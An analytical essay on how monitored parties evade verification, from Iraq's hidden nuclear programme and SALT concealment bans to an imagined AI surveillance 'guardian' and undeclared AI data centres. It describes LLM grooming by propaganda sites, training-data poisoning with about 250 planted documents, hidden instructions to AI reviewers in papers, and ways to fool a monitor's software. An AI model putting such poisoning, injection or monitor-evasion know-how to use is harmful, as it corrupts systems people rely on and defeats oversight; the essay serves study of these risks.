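Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency had published its model inspection agreement, and Iraqis could learn more from serving on its board and working with its staff. They knew that inspectors in practice checked only declared nuclear material, at agreed places, and visited the main research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year.

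The inspectors measured the declared reactor fuel accurately, and Iraq had little need to deceive them about it. Iraq worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere, including in other buildings at Tuwaitha. One method used huge electromagnets. The United States had tried this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it, so few outsiders were looking for it.

Iraq later admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in the fuel that the IAEA was checking. The inspection timetable mattered because Iraq had to take the fuel between visits. If visits are six months apart, taking fuel just after one leaves six months until the next, compared with an average of three months if the day is chosen at random. The IAEA estimated that a state could turn such fuel into bomb parts in a few weeks to three months, depending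 on whether it had been irradiated in a reactor. Inspectors found nothing missing in November 1990, and the bombing that began in January 1991 ended the scheme.

American sensors did little better at finding the hidden programme. The air war's planners had two nuclear targets at the start and eight by the end, but inspectors later identified more than twenty sites.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers kept inspectors out of one site. A few days later, the inspectors photographed lorries carrying away magnets used to enrich uranium, while Iraqi troops fired warning shots. Dust wiped from surfaces contained enriched uranium that Iraq had not declared. Iraq still kept its crash programme to build a nuclear weapon secret until 1995, when the official who had overseen its weapons programmes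 defected.

These powers depended on Iraq's defeat, so the IAEA needed reforms that other states would accept voluntarily. In 1992 its board confirmed that it could request special inspections of undeclared places. In 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. The protocol requires states to report much more, including uranium mining and the manufacture of certain enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places and take dust samples. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours at a site where they are already working.

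The method is still public, but the state can no longer avoid detection just by keeping secret work out of a few known rooms. It has to keep a large industry from leaving traces of uranium on walls, clothes and equipment.

A state can still refuse an inspection. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea after samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments could tell from the refusal that something was wrong, but not how much plutonium North Korea had.

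### When hiding is itself a violation

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to make concealment itself suspicious in the two agreements they signed in 1972 after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One limited missile defences and the other limited long-range missiles. Neither allowed inspectors to visit. Each government relied on its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites and listening posts. Both promised not to interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification.

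Such a rule makes a covered missile silo stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose that without the rule, 40 per cent of lawful sites and 80 per cent of unlawful ones are covered when a satellite passes. A cover then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so seeing one raises an observer's estimate that the site is unlawful from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the rule persuades lawful operators to cover only 4 per cent of their sites while cheats still cover 80 per cent, the ratio is 20, and a cover raises the estimate from 5 per cent to about 51 per cent. A cheat who leaves the site uncovered to avoid suspicion lets the satellite photograph the violation.

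A ban on deliberate concealment works only if states that comply with the treaty have little need to hide anything. SALT I therefore did not require either side to change its current construction practices, so the Soviet Union could go on building submarines under a roof. Under the ban, the United States objected to growing Soviet concealment in 1974 and later reported that the growth had stopped in early 1975. The Soviet Union objected to shelters that American crews put over silos during construction, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

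Applying the rule to coded signals was harder. During tests, missiles send measurements to the ground by radio, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 banned encrypting them when this impeded verification. But to prove a violation, the United States would have had to say which measurements it needed, which would have revealed its indicators. The START treaty of 1991 largely avoided the problem by banning nearly all such encryption and requiring each side to hand over recordings of the measurements. It also let each side ask the other to display its mobile launchers in the open, where satellites could see them.

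New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, also banned concealment that impeded verification. It expired on 5 February 2026, the day before DiNanno accused China of hiding a test.

### Why some published methods were easier to defeat

| System | How hard was the evidence to fake or suppress? | Who chose the time and place of observation? | Was hiding itself a violation? |
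|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-test network | Very hard for large explosions, easier for small ones | Stations are fixed but record continuously | Digging a cavity is legal |
| Car tests before 2015 | Easy, with software | Regulators, but they published the driving pattern | Yes |
| Inspections in Iraq before 1991 | Hard for declared fuel, but inspectors didn't look elsewhere | The agency, within an agreed list and a known routine | Failing to declare nuclear material was |
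| Satellites under SALT I | Hard for silos, easier for small objects | The satellite's owner, within predictable orbits | Yes |

The harm done by publishing a method seems to depend mostly on how hard the evidence is to fake. A nuclear tester has to change the explosion itself, and has to dig a bigger cavity for each extra kiloton. Volkswagen could write its software once and copy it into millions of cars at almost no cost. This difference explains why publishing station coordinates did little harm while publishing the driving pattern did a great deal, though four systems are too few to prove a rule.

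An observer whose evidence is easy to fake can benefit from checking at unpredictable times and places, as the new road tests for vehicle emissions and short-notice nuclear inspections do. Seismic stations don't need surprise because they record continuously. Neither approach helps if the observer's remit is too narrow. Daily visits to Iraq's declared nuclear fuel would have blocked its crash programme to use that fuel in a bomb, but would have missed the magnets it had built to enrich uranium in secret.

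Punishing concealment is less useful on its own. In the formula for deterring a violator, the penalty is multiplied by the chance of detection, and Volkswagen evidently thought that chance was very small. The SALT ban on concealment was more effective because satellites could see a cover over a silo even when they couldn't see what was under it. Such a ban works best where concealment is easier to detect than what it conceals, which is rarely true of software.

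## Whether an AI guardian with public methods would be fed false inputs

Car regulators check for a few pollutants, and the seismic network monitors for one kind of explosion. A guardian would have to watch for any act that might kill millions of people, including acts nobody has thought of yet.

### The argument for watching everybody

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't keep the recipe secret for long or take the materials away from everyone. They could punish offenders, but Bostrom thinks there is an "apocalyptic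 residual" of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people today.

States would then have to stop people who were still preparing. In Bostrom's illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the pictures and sound as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that covering everyone in the world, at $140 a year each, would cost less than 1 per cent of global output.

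He doesn't recommend building it. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He claims that a civilisation wanting general protection against black balls would need extremely effective preventive policing and a way to settle the worst problems between states. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises surveillance and world government as remedies, also interprets him as giving one reason in their favour and leaving the overall judgement open.

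Bostrom says that whether such a system is feasible depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from behaviour nobody wants to forbid. A deceiver can make the preparations less visible and more like innocent behaviour.

Officers make the decisions in Bostrom's system, but other writers would give more of the work to AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already proposed an "AI Nanny" in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). It would have mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, and would hold back far more powerful AI until people understood how to build it well. Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, objects that such a Nanny would be hard to control. He prefers an AI police force with narrower abilities, though it would still monitor the whole world. *Why They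 Disagree* (2025), a map of arguments about AI risk, records five speakers who say advanced AI could identify, neutralise or solve threats such as engineered pathogens.

Nielsen (2025) gives a reason to want this kind of protection even if AI systems never escape human control. He thinks the basic danger of very powerful AI is that it makes dangerous technologies easier to create, and that much research on making AI do what people intend does nothing to reduce this danger.

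### What people already feed to AI systems

Today's chatbots are much less capable than a guardian would have to be, but people already have reasons to deceive them. How they get their information is well known. They run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and many also search the web before answering. Anyone can add to what they read there by publishing a web page.

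In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The network, now known as the Pravda network, published about 3.6 million articles that year. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, consider it confirmed that the sites aim to influence chatbots and not human readers. The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic write only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

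NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, asking about each story with an innocent question, a leading one and a malign one. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the false story in 34 per cent of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48 per cent and gave no real answer in 18 per cent. An earlier NewsGuard audit, in July 2024, found that chatbots repeated false stories from a different Russian operation 32 per cent of the time, according to Lawfare.

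Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They ran 13 prompts four times on each of four chatbots in both Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. The chatbots cited the network's sites in 34 answers, usually while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. Only four answers used the sites to support a false claim.

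The two audits used different chatbots and questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own study is small and tested only one day's answers.

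They think "data voids" explain their results better than grooming does. A data void is a topic on which reputable sources have published little, so a chatbot uses whatever else it can find. All 34 citations came from prompts about narrow claims, while prompts about widely debunked ones produced none. But the two explanations are compatible. A propagandist trying to influence chatbots would do best on topics that nobody else had covered, and the citations would show the same pattern. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids for this reason.

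A guardian would often work in a data void. Thousands of journalists write about the war in Ukraine, but perhaps only the people who run a particular private laboratory have written about it. The low average in the study by Alyukov and colleagues is therefore only modestly reassuring.

False documents can also change a model permanently if they get into its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on ordinary text plus a few planted documents. About 250 planted documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, even though the largest model was trained on over twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. So a deceiver may not need to control a fixed share of a model's training data. However, the researchers could put their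 documents straight into the training data, and making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than giving it a false belief about the world.

Outsiders would first have to get planted text past the developers' filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces text planted on ordinary websites through those filters and concludes that it can reach training data. Filters usually score a page on a proxy for quality, such as how much it resembles Wikipedia, and a liar can write in that style.

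In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 computer-science papers contained instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review, hidden from human readers. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who were using AI against the rules. The report doesn't show whether the instructions changed any reviews. But a guardian would be exposed to the same trick, because much of what it read would come from the people it was investigating, some of whom would address it directly.

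Developers can respond by filtering their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes training a language model for European languages after removing the Pravda network and other sites under European Union sanctions, and filtering Russian-language text by topic. The network can get around a list of blocked sites by opening new ones. Filtering by topic is harder to evade, but it may remove accurate reports along with false ones, as suspicious human analysts have often done.

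### What greater intelligence can recover

A guardian might be far better at reasoning than these chatbots, or than any person. How much better reasoning helps depends on whether the guardian's sensors still register some difference between guilty and innocent sites.

Suppose a guardian takes many independent measurements at a site. Each is positive 55 per cent of the time if somebody there is preparing an attack and 45 per cent of the time if nobody is. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, a guardian that relies on one measurement is wrong 45 per cent of the time, while one that correctly combines 100 is wrong 16 per cent of the time.

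| Chance of a positive result with and without preparations | Error rate with 1 measurement | With 100 | With 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 45% | 16% | 2% |
| 51% and 49% | 49% | 42% | 34% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Intelligence makes a great difference in the first row, because people can't keep 400 weak clues in mind, while a machine could compare every purchase, journey and message without getting tired. In the last row, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the evidence is uninformative however intelligent the guardian is, though a more intelligent one would at least recognize this.

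Intelligence can also help the guardian choose a better measurement. If the invoices look the same either way, the guardian might think of testing the laboratory's waste water. It could also do something unexpected and watch the response, as Jones advised. Bostrom's officer does this on a small scale when he asks the wearer of a tag for a better view. But somebody has to collect the new evidence, and the guardian may lack the equipment, the time or the legal authority.

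The best argument for the guardian is that most of its adversaries would be weak. India needed an army regiment to deceive analysts who had a few satellites and watched only part-time. Somebody planning an attack alone would have to keep up a deception for weeks in front of cameras, microphones, shops, colleagues and relatives, without once contradicting himself. He would find it very hard to fool an intelligent machine that remembered everything he had done.

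But deceivers may have AI too. Keeping a lie consistent across many channels used to require teams of staff officers, and software could do much of that work. It could draft ten years of plausible laboratory records and check that none of the dates clashed. A deceiver also has to disguise only one project, and he knows which one, while the guardian has to examine everybody's.

Past forecasts that sensors would end concealment have done badly. Lin cites a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, that in the first quarter of the new century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. Sensors did improve enormously, as Fogleman expected, but adversaries adapted, and at the end of that period Ukraine could still drive trucks full of drones up to Russian air bases.

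AI probably favours deceivers most where the evidence is digital, because it makes false records, pictures and messages very easy to produce. It helps much less with faking or hiding physical things, such as heat or a tonne of missing chemicals. A guardian that relied on documents and video would therefore be much easier to fool than one that could send somebody to take samples.

How easily the guardian could be deceived also depends on how far it stays ahead of its adversaries. Goertzel's Nanny would restrain more powerful AI, which would help it keep its lead. A guardian watching a state with equally good AI would have no such lead. Even a guardian that was cleverer on average would still have some blind spots, and an adversary needs to find only one. For example, software may miss a striped truck that a child would recognise.

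### Undeterred attackers and irreparable mistakes

Random inspections can deter a government that fears being caught but not the people Bostrom worries about, so the guardian would have to stop those people before they acted.

It would also have to do so every time. If a single success would be catastrophic, the miss rate a society can accept depends on how many people try.

| Number of attempts | Miss rate that gives a 90% chance of stopping them all |
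|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 95 |
| 100 | 1 in 950 |
| 8,000 | 1 in 76,000 |

Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess, and *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Some who want to would never try. If there were ten attempts in a century rather than thousands, a guardian could have a much higher error rate and still probably prevent them all.

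Fewer plotters would make false alarms a bigger problem, however. Bostrom suggests that after the ruin of a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each genuine plotter. By that standard, the guardian could wrongly accuse one innocent person in 10,000 if there were 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, but only one in a million if there were 80. Few tests are that accurate, so the guardian would need an easy and harmless first response, such as asking a question.

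The table also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. They wouldn't be independent if the method were known, because adversaries would look for the same weakness and tell one another about it. A guardian might stop 99.9 per cent of ordinary plots but none that exploited one particular flaw. This would be hard to predict from its record, because anyone who found the flaw would have good reason to save it for something important.

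Other observers have learned from failure, as the IAEA did after Iraq and car regulators did after Volkswagen. A guardian could learn from exercises and from attacks it stopped, but it might not be able to learn from the first successful attack if the disaster were large enough. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in global output of more than half for over a decade. The survivors of such an event could still improve their guardian.

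The plotters' long preparations would help the guardian, as they helped the Americans in Cuba, but only if each day gave it a new chance of noticing the plot. Often it wouldn't get one, because a disguise that works one day will usually work the next.

### What a guardian could publish

Publishing details of the sensors would probably do the least harm, provided that they recorded continuously. Everyone who wore a freedom tag would know where it was and that it was switched on, and they couldn't schedule their activity around it as people can around satellite passes. But Bostrom would let people take off the tag in places with adequate sensors of their own, and a list of the rooms where those sensors were broken would be very useful to a plotter.

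As with any observer, publishing the indicators an AI guardian uses does more harm when they are easy to fake or avoid. A plotter can stop using certain phrases, but he can't do without a rare machine that his attack requires.

Publishing the software that judges the indicators would be worse than publishing a list of them, because an attacker with a copy could test disguises in private. If each disguise had a 1 per cent chance of passing, 300 tries would give him about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that passed. Trying them on the real guardian would very probably draw an officer's attention on the first attempt. A disguise that passes the software may still fail in practice, because he has to keep it up while preparing an attack.

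Above all, the guardian should keep its current beliefs secret. If it published how suspicious it was of each laboratory, every plotter could see whether a deception was working, as the Allies could from Enigma decrypts in 1944. It could publish its estimates after a case had closed, although a patient group would still learn from old cases.

Publishing the rules of response lets an adversary stay just below the threshold. It also makes it easier to trigger a response on purpose, a danger that ordinary observers seldom face. Because a guardian can have people arrested, someone could plant evidence to make a rival look like a bomb-maker. He could also set off so many alarms in one city that nobody was free to investigate another. The guardian can limit the damage by starting with questions and inspections that do little harm if the accusation is false, and by requiring evidence that is hard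 to plant before it takes harsher action.

### Why secrecy is dangerous too

If everything about the guardian were secret, citizens couldn't distinguish an honest one from one that a political faction had captured. Both would claim to have stopped terrible plots and say that the evidence had to stay classified. Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow the experiments that would show people a better alternative.

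His tag system includes checks on the officers by both AI and people. These would help against an officer who spied on a neighbour, but much less against a bad rule that every officer obeyed, and outsiders can challenge such a rule only if they know what it is.

Openness also helps correct mistakes. Someone the guardian wrongly accuses is often the only person who can explain the evidence, and he can't do that without seeing it. Plotters could exploit this by doing something harmless that gets them accused, then reading the file. Britain has faced a similar problem in some terrorism cases, where security-cleared lawyers examine secret evidence on behalf of people who aren't allowed to see it. Many lawyers dislike the arrangement because they can't freely discuss that evidence with the person they represent, but it is better than having nobody on the accused person's side examine it.

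AI makes it harder to decide whether to publish a guardian's methods because, as Lonergan notes, even the engineers who build modern AI systems struggle to trace how a system reached a particular decision. Publishing the software might therefore tell an innocent person almost nothing about why the guardian had stopped him, while giving a plotter something to practise on. The public would learn more from the laws that bind the guardian, the kinds of data it collects, the number of people it wrongly accuses, and the results of independent teams' attempts to fool it. Some of those results would have to stay secret until someone had fixed the weaknesses they revealed.

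Keeping the software secret also shuts out outside researchers who might find a flaw in it. The guardian's operators would have to let fairly many independent people examine it, and accept that some of what they learned would leak. For a system with this much power over people, I would expect abuse to be at least as likely as deception, so it seems right to accept some extra risk of deception.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

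Researchers who want governments to limit the training of powerful AI models face a smaller version of the same problem. A government could sign an agreement and then train a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre. The methods for finding such data centres would be public, because the governments under observation would have to agree to them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several methods that might work together. Monitors could study satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, as well as news reports and social media, then inspect suspicious sites. Suppliers' records could help because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides AI chips. At declared sites, cameras could show whether anyone removed chips, and inspectors could compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms. The IAEA already checks nuclear plants against their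 plans. Such checks matter because a country can hide work at a known site, as Iraq did with its enrichment work in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes banning AI data centres from sharing a site with other computing, because a state could otherwise attribute a high electricity reading to ordinary machines. It would also keep them away from sensitive military facilities, where the state would have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out because they might see secrets. Both rules remove innocent explanations, much as the SALT ban on concealment did.

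In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine one hiding place, the seabed, in detail. They consider a cluster equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw about 150 to 200 megawatts and fill 75 to 100 steel capsules. Nobody has built anything close to this size. A commercial installation near Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, and it is only partly submerged.

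Once running, the cluster would be hard to detect with most sensors. Satellites have followed the warm water from a South Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 kilometres, but that station was about 30 times as powerful and released its heat at the surface. Teague and colleagues calculate that at a depth of 35 metres, a current of only 0.17 metres a second would keep the warming within 0.3°C, which is no more than the sea's natural variation. In very calm water the surface might warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a state would avoid sheltered bays.

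An underwater microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres of the cluster to pick up the hum of its transformers. That usually means inside the state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so the sound alone wouldn't identify its source. A small underwater vehicle with sonar could identify it, but the state would probably notice the vehicle.

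Construction is much harder to hide. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a cluster needs. Radar satellites can spot these ships even when their position transponders are off. A government that knows monitors are watching the ships still has to use one of them or build its own. But if it laid the cable before monitoring began, or disguised the work as a commercial project, watching the ships would not reveal the cluster.

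Repairs would cause further trouble. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land often fix such faults by unplugging a part and cleaning it. Under water, the operator would need a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship, which satellites could see.

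Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data centre in a mine or an ordinary industrial building than underwater, because chips can arrive in normal deliveries and nobody wonders why workers go in every day. The finished site may be easier to detect than an underwater one, but it has a better cover story, since many factories use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Inspectors would need evidence that distinguishes a factory from a data centre, such as whether raw materials go in and products come out.

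A state could also try to mislead the monitors or keep them out. Teague and colleagues mention acoustic decoys and closed areas of sea, and argue that such measures would attract suspicion, as would refusing to allow underwater microphones. This argument is less convincing at sea than it was for missile silos, because a country with nuclear submarines has a good reason to keep foreign microphones away from its coast whether or not it has hidden a data centre there. Its refusal would be stronger evidence of a hidden data centre if the agreement had first offered a way to search for one without tracking submarines. For example, both sides could jointly operate underwater vehicles that surveyed only agreed strips of seabed.
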